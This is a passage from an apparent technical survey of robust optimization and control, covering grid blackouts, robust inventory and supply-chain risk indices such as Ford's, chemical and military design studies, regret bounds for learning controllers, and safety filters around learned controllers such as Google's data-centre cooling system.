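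The n-1 rule covered the loss of the line, and the grid would have passed that test because planners' models assumed that the data centres would stay connected. To include the real event, planners needed to treat the line fault and the disconnection of all the nearby data centres as a single failure. This is easy to add once planners know about it, but before July 2024 grid operators had little information about the relevant settings, which were inside customers' equipment.

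### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, identified a cascade of excessive voltages. As voltage rose, protection systems disconnected generators. Some of these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields but delivers no net energy, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections.

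Spain lost roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MW of generation before the collapse became unstoppable, less than the sudden 3,000 MW loss that the continental European grid holds enough fast reserve to cover. An uncertainty set defined in megawatts would have included the initial loss, but a plan based on that set would still have failed.

Standard unit commitment models cannot represent such a cascade because, to keep the equations linear, they treat voltage as constant and the same everywhere. Allowing for a wider range of demand or wind does not help, since no value of either produces excessive voltage in the model. The blackout resembles the newspaper seller's van breakdown in this respect, except that grid engineers had more detailed models that included voltage.

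A Spanish government report from June 2025 found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control voltage on the day of the April 2025 blackout. One became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. A version of the n-1 rule that covered the loss of any one of these plants would have required a spare, which might have strengthened voltage control.

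One spare plant might not have been enough, because the government report also found that several of the remaining plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica emphasized this finding in its defence, while plant owners blamed the operator's scheduling. Most wind and solar plants were operating under rules that did not let them adjust to the voltage. A plausible uncertainty set would have had to include one missing plant, several weak responses and the voltages at which generators disconnect. Finding a schedule that withstands every combination of these requires the full, non-convex network equations, which make the worst-case search much harder than in the New England study.

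## Robust methods in supply chains and process plants, 2004–2026

Manufacturers have no shared worst-case rule like the n-1 rule that grid operators use, so each one decides how much stock to hold, how many suppliers to use and how much spare capacity to build into a plant. Researchers have offered robust methods for these decisions since about 2004. In the best-documented case of a company using one, Ford assessed how bad each failure could be but mostly let its managers choose how to protect against it.

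### A stock rule without a demand distribution

Inventory planners usually assume a distribution of demand and find the cheapest ordering rule by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last period. The calculation becomes unmanageable when many warehouses supply one another. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Aurélie Thiele replaced the distribution with a range for each period's demand and a limit, or budget, on the total error, as in *The Price of Robustness*.

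Suppose a warehouse pays h for each unit left over at the end of a week and p for each unit that customers are still waiting for. It plans its orders in advance:

1. Let Aₖ be the most by which total demand over the first k weeks can differ from the forecast. If each week's demand can be wrong by up to d and the budget is Γₖ, then Aₖ = dΓₖ.
2. Suppose the warehouse has ordered x more than the forecast total. In the worst case it has x + Aₖ units left over, which cost h(x + Aₖ), or it is short by Aₖ − x units, which cost p(Aₖ − x).
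3. The larger of these costs is lowest when they are equal, which gives x = Aₖ(p − h)/(p + h).

The warehouse can therefore add this cushion to the forecast and plan as if demand were certain. With h = 1, p = 9 and d = 60, a budget of 4 over 16 weeks gives a cushion of 192 units, compared with 768 without a budget. The plan comes from a linear program, or a mixed-integer program if each order also has a fixed cost, and this remains true for networks of warehouses.

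Like the usual stochastic rule, the resulting rule tops up the stock to a target level. But the budget relies on errors in different weeks partly cancelling, and a target for a single week has to cover that week alone. A warehouse that reorders weekly should therefore recalculate the plan each time. If the forecast is 100 and the coming week's demand could be between 40 and 160, the target is 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 148.

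A stochastic planner who believes demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 would choose a target of 138.4, which covers demand in nine weeks out of ten. The table compares the two targets, assuming orders arrive immediately.

| Actual weekly demand | Average cost, target 138.4 | Average cost, target 148 |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 52.6 | 55.0 |
| Mean 115 | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| Mean 85 | 57.9 | 64.9 |
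| Standard deviation 45 | 87.5 | 81.0 |
| Worst single week between 40 and 160 | 194 | 108 |

The robust target costs 4% more when the assumed distribution is right. It costs 12% less when mean demand is higher than expected and 12% more when it is lower. Shortages are so expensive here that the rule protects mainly against high demand. A planner using a stochastic model could reach the same target by assuming a standard deviation of about 37, so for one warehouse the robust rule amounts to a larger safety stock. Its main practical advantage is in networks too large for dynamic programming. Bertsimas and Thiele reported that their method often outperformed dynamic programming in simulations they described as preliminary.

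Ben-Tal and colleagues applied adjustable robust optimization to supply contracts in *Retailer-Supplier Flexible Commitments Contracts* (2005). The retailer commits in advance to an order for each period, which helps the supplier plan, and pays a penalty if it later orders a different amount. The commitments are fixed at the start, while each order is an affine function of the demand observed so far. The method minimizes the worst-case total cost over an uncertainty set for demand, balancing the penalties for changing orders against the cost of holding stock or running out.

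### Ford's exposure index

Besides uncertain demand, companies face the risk that suppliers stop delivering. In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted a company that supplied Ford's own suppliers, and Ford had to halt global production of one of its most profitable product lines. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the method that MIT and Ford developed in response over three years.

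Ford bought directly from 1,400 companies with about 4,400 sites. Its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of them all would take two or three years and be obsolete by the end. Nobody could say how likely a fire or flood was at each site, so the researchers postponed that question and asked what Ford would lose if a site stopped, whatever the cause.

The first input is the time to recover, which is how long a disrupted site would need to return to full operation. For each site, a linear program then finds Ford's best response over that time. The variables are production at the remaining plants and the lost sales lⱼ of each product, and the objective is to minimize Σ fⱼlⱼ, where fⱼ is the profit on one unit. Production, existing stock and lost sales must together cover demand during the outage, and no plant can exceed its capacity. The minimum lost profit is the site's performance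 impact. Dividing it by the highest impact of any site gives the risk exposure index.

For example, a carmaker might sell 100 cars a day at a profit of 2,000 each. One site makes a sensor that every car needs, and the carmaker has 500 sensors in stock. If the site failed and took 14 days to recover, the carmaker would lose the sale of 900 cars, or 1.8 million in profit. If a second site could supply 40 sensors a day during that time, the loss would fall to 340 cars, or 680,000.

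Suppliers usually provide the recovery times, and they have reason to sound reliable. The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* reports that the information they gave tended to be optimistic, so the researchers also calculated the time to survive, the longest outage that would cause no loss. For the sensor, this time is five days with one site and just over eight with two. An error in the supplier's estimate of the recovery time hardly matters if the time to survive is far longer than the estimate, but Ford needs to question the supplier closely if the time to survive is short.

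Like the n-1 rule, the index covers one failure at a time, but it only ranks the failures, and managers must decide what to do about them.

### What Ford found

Simchi-Levi and colleagues masked Ford's data in their published results. In a run covering the suppliers of Ford's North American assembly plants, 2,773 of 4,534 sites would have caused no loss, and 408 had a very high impact. Elsewhere they write that 2,600 sites had some impact, which does not fit these counts and may refer to a different run.

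A site's impact was not clearly related to how much Ford spent there, and some of the largest exposures came from cheap, standard parts, including a sensor that the purchasing department had paid little attention to. A two-week stoppage at one of the newly identified high-impact sites would have cost Ford between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue, depending on the site. Ford had also been monitoring more than 400 sites that posed no significant risk.

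Purchasing staff used the system to decide which suppliers needed protection and to track exposure daily as stocks changed. When political trouble broke out in one region, they used it to identify the critical suppliers there and look for alternatives. The trade publication SCDigest adds that some sites had enough cover for many months, sometimes almost a year, which gave Ford an opportunity to reduce stock. The evidence shows that the system helped Ford find risks and redirect attention, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues, several of whom worked at Ford, do not estimate how much the method saved in an actual disruption.

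The length of an outage is also uncertain once it has begun, and the best allocation of parts for a short outage may be poor for a long one. The researchers added an algorithm that looks for an allocation that is best at every possible length. If none exists, it finds one that no other allocation matches or beats at every length. This part of the system does use an uncertainty set, with the length of the outage as the only unknown.

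*Disruption Risk Mitigation in Supply Chains* (2019) criticizes the original index for treating recovery times as fixed and allowing at most one site to fail. If two sites can each cover for the other, both look safe under the single-failure assumption, although one flood could close them both. The Ford model can represent simultaneous failures, but someone has to specify which ones. The 2019 paper instead uses partial information about probabilities to measure the worst-case CVaR of lost sales, which makes its method distributionally robust.

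The chip shortage that began in late 2020 shows why common causes matter. Carmakers around the world competed for the same components for months, and a backup supplier was little help if it was short of chips too. Simchi-Levi and colleagues had warned in 2015 that the industry had very few suppliers of electronic components because it had no common standards for them. They also noted that backup suppliers become congested when several firms turn to them at once, and that the model could be extended to allow for this.

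### A distillation column that can adjust

Designers of chemical plants face a similar choice, but with oversized equipment instead of stock. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025), Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues at the Fraunhofer ITWM institute and the chemical company BASF studied a simulated column that separates methanol from methyl formate. The column's size and heat exchangers are fixed once it is built, but operators can still adjust the heating and the reflux ratio, which sets how much condensed vapour flows back into the column.

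The column had to meet purity and capacity limits in 28 cases, which combined different loads, feed compositions and values of a physical property of the mixture. Like the New England scheduling method, the algorithm adds the most damaging cases as it finds them. It needed six cases, which cut the computing time from more than seven hours to 19 minutes.

Five nominal designs each fell short in 15 to 17 of the 28 cases. These include cases in which the column worked but cost more to run than the nominal calculation had predicted. The more serious failures, in which no adjustment could satisfy the limits, occurred in 7 to 15 cases per design.

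The table compares the three kinds of design. Costs are relative to the highest values among the nominal designs, and the robust operating costs are for the worst case.

| Design | Capital cost | Operating cost | Column diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.34–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.96–1.01 m |
| Robust, adjustable | 0.39–0.97 | 0.95–1.05 | 1.07–1.13 m |
| Robust, no adjustment | 0.50–0.74 | 1.25–1.46 | 1.26–1.37 m |

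Without adjustment, one setting has to work in every case, so the column must be much larger and use far more energy. Allowing for adjustment removes most of this extra cost. Under nominal conditions, the more expensive adjustable designs cost no more to run than a nominal design with the same capital cost, so their price of robustness was zero. However, robustness raised the capital cost of the cheapest possible column by 14%.

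The guarantee covers the 28 cases but not every combination between them, and the results come from a simulation rather than a working column. BASF has nevertheless built a display of the "price of robustness", the nominal performance lost by making a design robust, into CHEMASIM, its in-house simulator. Engineers can change the design with a slider and see the loss immediately.

### Placing military stocks

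In military logistics, the adversary assumed in worst-case design is an actual opponent who chooses where to strike. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, simulated the placement of aircraft, munitions and fuel at military bases. Their robust optimizer first places assets where expected value is highest. A simulated enemy then gives more weight to the attacks that would hurt this placement most, and the two steps repeat until the placement stops changing.

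In a test with 20 assets, the most robust setting raised readiness under hostile scenarios by 18.3% but lowered the average strategic value of the chosen bases by 10.7%. Norris and colleagues write that most of the gain is available for a loss of strategic value below 3%, but their own figures contradict this. With a 2.1% loss, readiness rose by only 3.7%, about a fifth of the full gain. Gotoh and colleagues showed that the first step towards robustness often sacrifices little average performance when a decision can change smoothly, but here the optimizer has to move whole assets from one base to another, and the three smallest robustness settings brought no improvement.

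The method also did not consistently beat simpler ones. It did far better than ordinary optimization when misleading intelligence made the most valuable base look safe and the enemy could see the placement. When intelligence already pointed to a threat to that base and the enemy could see everything, it did less than half as well as the ordinary placement. In a broader comparison across two regions, it scored slightly below a placement based on expected values alone, and a direct worst-case rule scored highest. The simulation therefore supports planning for hostile scenarios but gives little reason to prefer this algorithm.

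### Why firms use simpler protection

Public accounts of use by companies mostly describe stress tests and recovery targets. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Toyota announced a programme to cut recovery times throughout its supply chain to two weeks, according to SCDigest. A 2014 news release headed *Researcher's Risk Exposure Index (REI) used by the UN Office for Disaster* says that Ford's method was beginning to influence thinking outside business, a weaker claim than its title makes. BASF's display is the clearest sign that formal robust optimization has reached a company's engineers, but its installation does not show that anyone has used it to build a plant.

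Simple protection can provide a robust guarantee. A carmaker with 14 days' stock of a part can withstand any stoppage of up to 14 days at that part's supplier, whether the cause is a fire, a strike or something unforeseen. Longer stoppages are always worse, so finding the worst case does not require a search algorithm. Toyota's target instead shortens the stoppage that the stock has to cover.

Managers can also judge a buffer of inexpensive parts without knowing precisely how likely a stoppage is. The carmaker with one sensor site needs 900 more sensors to cover a 14-day stoppage. Each sensor costs 5, and storage and capital cost 20% of the stock's value a year, so the extra stock costs 900 a year. It would prevent a loss of 1.8 million in such a stoppage, so it is worthwhile if the annual chance of one exceeds 1 in 2,000. For a seat that costs 1,000, the same cover costs 180,000 a year and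 is worthwhile only if the annual chance exceeds 10%, so the manager needs a careful estimate of that chance.

A formal uncertainty set requires more information. Simchi-Levi and colleagues explain that carmakers know much less about their suppliers' suppliers, who have historically been reluctant to share details. They also cite research showing that managers tend to distrust or disregard precise probability estimates. It is easier to discuss a named site's recovery time and dollar loss with a supplier than an error budget spread across thousands of sites.

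However, simpler protection is not always easy to arrange. Extra stock conflicts with lean production, and even small buffers add up across the 130,000 different parts Ford used. A second source is hard to find for many cheap parts because only a few manufacturers remain, and Ford spent too little with some of them to demand a backup site. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest redesigning products to use more standard components, so that Ford would buy enough from each supplier to insist on a second site.

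## Controllers that learn online: regret and robustness compared, 2017–2026

A controller that learns online updates its model as data arrive, whereas the operators of an adjustable distillation column change its settings in response to measurements but keep the same model. The X-15 and the Rohrs simulations had shown how adaptation can end in instability. From 2017, researchers combined robust control with modern statistics to work out how much performance a controller loses while it learns, and when a fixed robust design would do better.

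### Regret in control

Suppose the plant obeys xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where w is random noise and the controller does not know the matrices A and B. As in the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Let J* be the lowest average cost per step that a controller could achieve if it knew A and B. The regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = Σ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) − T·J*

A fixed controller whose average cost is 10% above J* has regret proportional to T. If a learning controller's regret grows more slowly than T, its average excess cost tends to zero. But low regret does not guarantee safe learning, because the system can oscillate violently near the start with little effect on the long-run average.

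### Estimate, bound the error, then design

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed learning a rough model first and then designing for every plant that the data leave plausible:

1. Run N short experiments with random control signals, and estimate A and B by least squares.
2. Bound the errors in both estimates. A theorem gives such bounds, but the bootstrap usually gives tighter ones. It simulates the fitted model many times, re-estimates A and B from each simulation and takes, say, the 95th percentile of the errors.
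3. Choose a controller that is stable for every error within the bounds. Let h be the H-infinity norm of the closed loop, scaled by the error bounds. If h is below 1, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability, and the real root-mean-square cost is at most the nominal one divided by 1 − h. The program minimizes this limit.

With probability 1 − δ and enough experiments, the relative excess cost is at most

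C √((n + p) log(1/δ)/N)

for n states and p control signals. Four times as many experiments therefore halve the bound. The factor C is larger if the best controller needs large gains or leaves the loop sensitive to disturbances, and smaller if the experiments excite every mode of the plant. Heavily damped plants are easy to control but hard to learn, and unstable plants are the reverse.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant with three weakly linked states, each growing by about 1% a step without control. After 60 experiments of six steps, the nominal controller stabilized the real plant in only about 80 of 100 trials. When it worked, it often performed better than the robust one. But the nominal calculation gave no warning of the 20 or so failures, whereas a solver reports that the robust program has no solution if the errors are too large.

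Much of the robust controller's excess cost came from minimizing a loose upper bound on the cost. When Dean and colleagues instead minimized the nominal cost and kept robustness only as a stability requirement, the excess fell by nearly a factor of ten.

### Why trusting the estimate eventually wins

Certainty equivalence means treating the latest estimate as the truth, so it is nominal optimization repeated with fresh data. Its excess cost grows as the square of the estimation error, because the cost is flat at its minimum. The 2017 bound on the robust controller's excess cost grows in proportion to the error.

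For a plant with one state, A = B = 1 and Q = R = 1, the best gain is 0.618. If the estimates of A and B are both wrong by 5%, the certainty-equivalent controller's cost is at most about 0.6% above the optimum; with 10% errors, it is up to about 2.7% above. For 5% errors, the robust theorem's upper bound on root-mean-square cost is 65% above the optimum. However, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* points out that theory can guarantee the certainty-equivalent controller is stable only when the error is much smaller.

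The difference between linear and squared errors also determines how fast regret grows. A learner usually has to add random noise to its control signal to identify the plant, and this noise has a cost:

1. Noise of variance s² costs about Ts² over T steps.
2. It reduces the estimation error to about 1/(s√T).
3. If the excess cost per step is proportional to the error, the total excess is √T/s. Balancing this against Ts² gives s² = T^(−1/3) and a regret of about T^(2/3).
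4. If the excess is proportional to the squared error, the total is 1/s². The best choice is then s² = T^(−1/2), with a regret of about √T.

Ignoring constants, regret after a million steps is 10,000 if it grows as T^(2/3) and 1,000 if it grows as T^(1/2). Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved the T^(2/3) rate for an algorithm that re-estimates the plant and redesigns its robust controller at the end of successively longer periods. The algorithm must start with a controller that stabilizes the plant, and with high probability it keeps the plant stable throughout. They also proved that this algorithm cannot beat T^(2/3). That limit comes from the amount of noise the algorithm adds, so the result does not show that every robust learner is held to the same rate.

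Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can improve on √T regret in general, which ruled out the logarithmic growth in T that other researchers had hoped for. The obstacle is that a learner that controls the plant well may not get the data it needs to identify the plant. In the example above, a plant with A = 1.062 and B = 1.1 responds to the gain of 0.618 exactly as the plant with A = B = 1 does, although its best gain is 0.639. A learner that always uses 0.618 can never tell the two apart, but departing from that gain increases regret if the plant is the one with A = B = 1. Åström had made a similar point about the Rohrs simulations.

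These rates describe how regret grows, but they are a poor guide to how long learning takes. Simchowitz and Foster bound the excess cost by a constant times the squared error. For the one-state plant, their constant is about 6,700, while the true ratio of excess cost to squared error in the 5% case is about 2.

### Keeping every model that fits the data

The robust learner needs a stabilizing controller to start with, and there may not be one if the plant is very uncertain. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this case. John Doyle, who had found the LQG counterexample, was a co-author. The controller keeps track of the set of models consistent with the data, picks one of them, and applies a control law that tolerates small errors in that model.

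Suppose xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where a lies between −2 and 2 and the disturbance w never exceeds 0.5 in size. The goal is to keep x between −1 and 1. No fixed gain can stabilize the plant for every a in this range. The learner works as follows:

1. It keeps every value of a for which |xₜ₊₁ − axₜ − uₜ| ≤ 0.5 at every step so far.
2. It takes the midpoint of the remaining range as its estimate â.
3. It applies u = −âx. If â is correct, the next state is at most 0.5 in size.

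A state beyond 1 therefore proves that â was wrong and shows in which direction, so each such mistake removes at least half of the remaining range. If the plant starts at zero, the learner makes at most three mistakes, and the state never exceeds 3. The general bound from Ho and colleagues, which also covers an unknown control effect, is 91 mistakes for the same range of a. Their bound on the size of the state grows exponentially with the initial uncertainty.

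A limit on the number of mistakes is a stronger guarantee than low regret, because average loss can tend to zero while mistakes continue forever. This guarantee also requires the designer to know how large the disturbances can be, since a single larger one could make the learner discard the true model.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, with 900 combinations of masses, lengths and friction. The learner succeeded within 12 seconds in 80% of cases, compared with 99% for a controller that knew the true parameters. Both always succeeded within 50 seconds.

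### A pole that shifts

All the learning guarantees above assume that the plant stays the same. The following example, which is not from these papers, shows what happens when it changes. The plant is again xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + wₜ, but the disturbance now has variance 1 and no fixed limit. The cost is the average of x². The pole a may lie anywhere between 0.8 and 2.0. It is 0.8 for the first 1,000 steps, then jumps to 2.0.

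Under the control law u = −kx with gain k, the average cost is 1/(1 − (a − k)²). The lowest possible cost is 1, at k = a, and the loop is stable only if k is within 1 of a. The fixed robust gain is 1.4, the middle of the range of a. Its cost is 1.56 at both ends of the range and never higher, even if the pole moves at every step.

The learner sets k equal to its least-squares estimate of a. The effect of the control signal is known, so the learner needs no added noise, and its regret over the first 1,000 steps is only about 7. When the pole jumps from 0.8 to 2.0, k is still close to 0.8, so the state starts to grow by 20% a step. The estimate is now an average of 0.8 and 2.0, weighted by the sums of x² before and after the jump. As the state grows, the new data count for more, until the estimate passes 1.0 and the loop is stable again.

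The table compares five controllers. The third column assumes that the state is 1 at the jump and that no further disturbances arrive.

| Controller | Average cost before the jump | Largest state after the jump | Average cost long after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed nominal gain, 0.8 | 1.00 | no limit | infinite |
| Fixed robust gain, 1.4 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Learner using all data | 1.00 | 6.9 | 1.00 |
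| Learner using the last 50 steps | 1.02 | 1.8 | 1.02 |
| Learner with gain kept between 1.1 and 1.7 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 |

The learner that uses all its data changes its estimate more slowly as the data accumulate. If the jump came after 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, its state would reach about 68. Even when the jump comes after 1,000 steps, the learner's cost per step stays above that of the fixed robust gain for roughly 300 steps afterward. The extra cost over those steps is about equal to what the learner had saved, relative to the robust gain, before the jump.

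Forgetting old data nearly removes this problem and raises the cost by about 2%. But if the pole jumped more often than every 50 steps, the data would always be a mixture of old and new. Limiting the gain to between 1.1 and 1.7 is safer, because every gain in that interval stabilizes every pole in the range. The cost is 1.10 once the learner has settled and rises to at most 5.3 while the learner adjusts to the jump. This is the projection method from adaptive control, with limits taken from a robust design.

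The consistent-set method, by contrast, can only shrink its range, so after a jump no value of a would fit all the data. An engineer could treat this as an alarm and restart from the full range, at the risk of a few more mistakes each time.

### When the disturbances are the unknown

Regret-optimal control uses the word "regret" for a different comparison. The designer knows the plant, and the benchmark is a clairvoyant controller that knows all future disturbances. Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, minimize

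max over w of [cost of the controller − cost of the clairvoyant controller]

where w ranges over all disturbance sequences with total energy of at most 1. An H-infinity controller minimizes the largest cost itself, so it concentrates on disturbances that would be expensive for anyone. The regret-optimal controller instead concentrates on those for which foresight would help most. It adds to the LQR signal a correction based on past disturbances. An earlier paper, *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020), found such controllers by converting the problem into an H-infinity one.

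The table applies the formulas to the one-state plant with A = B = Q = R = 1.

| Design | Average cost under white noise | Largest cost per unit of disturbance energy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 1.62 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| Regret-optimal | 1.82 | 2.37 | 1.37 |
| H-infinity | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The regret-optimal design is within 12% of the best average cost and within 19% of the best worst case. Sabag and colleagues found a similar compromise across a range of simulated plants, and *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) reports one for controllers that cannot measure every state. But the regret-optimal controller does not learn the plant, so it offers no special protection if a pole shifts.

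In *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, Al Taha and Bitar (2025) apply the idea to unknown noise distributions by minimizing the worst expected regret over all distributions whose mean and covariance lie near given values. The problem becomes a convex program, equivalent to the nominal problem with a regularizing penalty.

*Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (2026) uses a weaker benchmark, the best controller that knows the noise distribution but not the future. For a single decision with a quadratic cost, the nominal choice has the lowest worst-case regret however large the ambiguity set is. With more than one step, this is generally not true, probably because the same unknown distribution produces every disturbance, so early disturbances contain information about later ones that the nominal controller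 does not use.

Ordinary distributional robustness, without regret, can also sacrifice little nominal performance. In the simulations in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), the robust controller greatly reduced worst-case cost and lost almost nothing when the nominal distribution was correct. In all three studies, the designer fixes the ambiguity set before the controller starts, so the results are evidence about handling unfamiliar noise, not about learning a plant that changes.

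### Choosing between them

A fixed robust gain is the better choice if one gain can handle the whole plausible range of plants and the plant may change faster than a controller can learn from data. It also suits plants for which even one large excursion is unacceptable. Its performance loss is permanent, so it becomes harder to justify the longer the plant stays the same.

If engineers can experiment before the plant goes into service but have little data, the learn-then-robustify method of Dean and colleagues is safer than certainty equivalence, which treats the estimated model as exact. With plentiful data and a stable plant, certainty equivalence performs better. Engineers can reduce its main risk by checking that each new gain stabilizes every model within the error bounds before using it, or by letting a separate safety filter override the controller.

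The consistent-set method is most useful when the range is too wide for any fixed gain, the disturbances have a reliable limit, and early mistakes are tolerable. Regret-optimal control suits a well-known plant whose disturbances may be neither random noise nor the worst possible.

All these learning methods also need the right form of model. A least-squares learner that fits a first-order model to the Rohrs plant can produce very narrow confidence intervals for the two parameters even though the model omits the plant's fast modes. The robust design of Dean and colleagues would cover those modes only if the engineer enlarged the error bounds to include them, because a bootstrap that simulates the fitted model cannot reveal dynamics the model leaves out.

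## AI-run infrastructure: how learned controllers are given safety guarantees, 2016–2026

The theorems about learning controllers mostly cover simple models with a few unknown parameters. The controllers that companies use to run cooling plants are neural networks, and engineers can prove very little about those directly. They usually put the guarantee in a simpler layer around the network, which limits the network's actions. The network then minimizes average cost within those limits.

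### Planning inside a tube

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, applies only the first action, then measures the result and plans again. The tube-based version leaves enough room around the plan for any disturbance within a stated bound.

Suppose a server room must stay at or below 27°C. The servers warm it by 1°C every five minutes. Cooling removes u degrees in the same time, where u can be anything from 0 to 1.5. Changes the model does not predict, w, add or remove up to 0.2°C per step:

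next temperature = temperature + 1 − u + w

1. The planner chooses cooling levels and predicts temperatures as if w were zero.
2. A feedback rule corrects the plan. If the room is e degrees warmer than planned, the rule adds 0.185e to the cooling.
3. Each step therefore keeps 81.5% of the old error and adds at most 0.2°C. The error cannot exceed 0.2°C after one step, 0.36°C after two, or 0.2/0.185 = 1.08°C at any time.
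4. The planner subtracts these amounts from the limit, so its long-run plans stay below 25.9°C. It also keeps 0.2 of the cooling range free at each end for the corrections.

The real temperature never passes 27°C as long as w stays within its bound. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the same recursion, also with a rate of 0.815, to a two-wheeled balancing robot. Without the feedback rule, temperature errors could reach 2°C after ten steps. Correcting the whole error at once would keep it within 0.2°C, but the cooling might have to change by 0.4 from one step to the next, which may be too fast for real chillers.

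### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the plan with a condition on the current action. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the server room, h is 27 minus the temperature. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The controller must satisfy

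dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The system may approach the edge quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and cannot cross. At each instant a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly, finds the action closest to the desired one that meets the condition.

With five-minute steps, the rule might allow the room to lose at most half its margin in one step. At 26.5°C the margin is 0.5°C, so the next temperature must be at most 26.75°C even if w is 0.2. This requires cooling of at least 0.95. If a learned controller outputs 0.4 to save energy, the program returns 0.95.

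*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when the model is wrong. If w is really 0.5 at every step in the server room, the rule lets the temperature exceed the 27°C limit by at most 0.6°C, because it requires more cooling the further the temperature is above the limit. At 0.6°C over, it requires all 1.5 of the available cooling.

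The condition is useless if the action has no immediate effect on h. Braking changes a car's speed first and its distance from an obstacle only afterwards, so a barrier based on distance alone cannot be used to choose the braking force. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows that even unlimited actuators do not help in such a case, and points to higher-order barriers that also account for speed. These barriers can require more than the actuators can deliver, and then the program has no solution. For linear systems with linear limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify in advance where this can happen.

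### One step of a safety filter

A safety filter changes the learned controller's proposed action only if necessary. The barrier program above is one kind. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a predictive kind, which plans several steps ahead. It searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, stays within tightened limits, and ends in a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe.

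Suppose the chillers can raise the cooling by at most 0.3 per step. The room is at 26°C, the last cooling level was 0.5, and the network proposes 0.4.

1. With cooling of 0.4, the next temperature is at most 26 + 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 26.8°C, which is within the limit.
2. One step later the cooling can have risen only to 0.7, and the temperature could reach 27.3°C. No safe plan starts with 0.4.
3. The lowest first action that has a safe plan is 0.57. If the cooling then rises as fast as it can, to 0.87, 1.17 and 1.47, the worst-case temperatures are 26.6, 26.97, 27.0 and 26.7°C.
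4. The filter applies 0.57 and discards the rest of the plan. Five minutes later it starts again with a new measurement.

A filter that checked only one step ahead would have accepted 0.4. That would have been fine on an ordinary day, when w is zero, because the room would have peaked at 26.9°C. The filter adds the extra cooling for robustness, and adds none if the network proposes 0.57 or more.

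If w is actually 0.5, the guarantee fails. After the filter's action of 0.57, the room reaches 26.9°C and the filter can no longer find a safe plan. Even if cooling increases at the maximum rate, the temperature passes 27°C at the next step and settles at 27.9°C. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail in this way. To steer the system back within its limits, they add a second optimization problem, which always has a solution because it allows the limits to be broken at a penalty. Here the temperature could not return below 27°C until the load fell, because full cooling only just balances the heat.

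| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tube-based control | Every limit holds at every step | Disturbances and model errors stay within the bound, and the tightened limits leave room for a plan |
| Barrier function | The system never leaves the safe region | The action affects the barrier, and a permitted action exists everywhere in the region |
| Predictive filter | A safe plan always exists | One exists at the start, errors stay within the bound, and the backup controller works |

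None of these assumptions concerns the learned controller, so the same filter could check the actions of a neural network, a language model or a person. The filter has to run somewhere the learned controller cannot change it.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of actions. The system then picks, from the combinations that satisfy its safety constraints, the one with the lowest predicted energy use (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

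Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The AI system drops actions it has low confidence in and checks the rest against limits that the data-centre operators set. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI breaks a constraint, control moves automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can switch back to the ordinary on-site rules at any time.

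At launch, energy use per unit of cooling was about 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was around 30% below. Because the comparison is with the plants' own past, the reduction could partly reflect other changes made in the meantime. Google also accepted smaller savings by confining the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao do not estimate how much smaller the savings were as a result.

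### Two buildings and a few other plants

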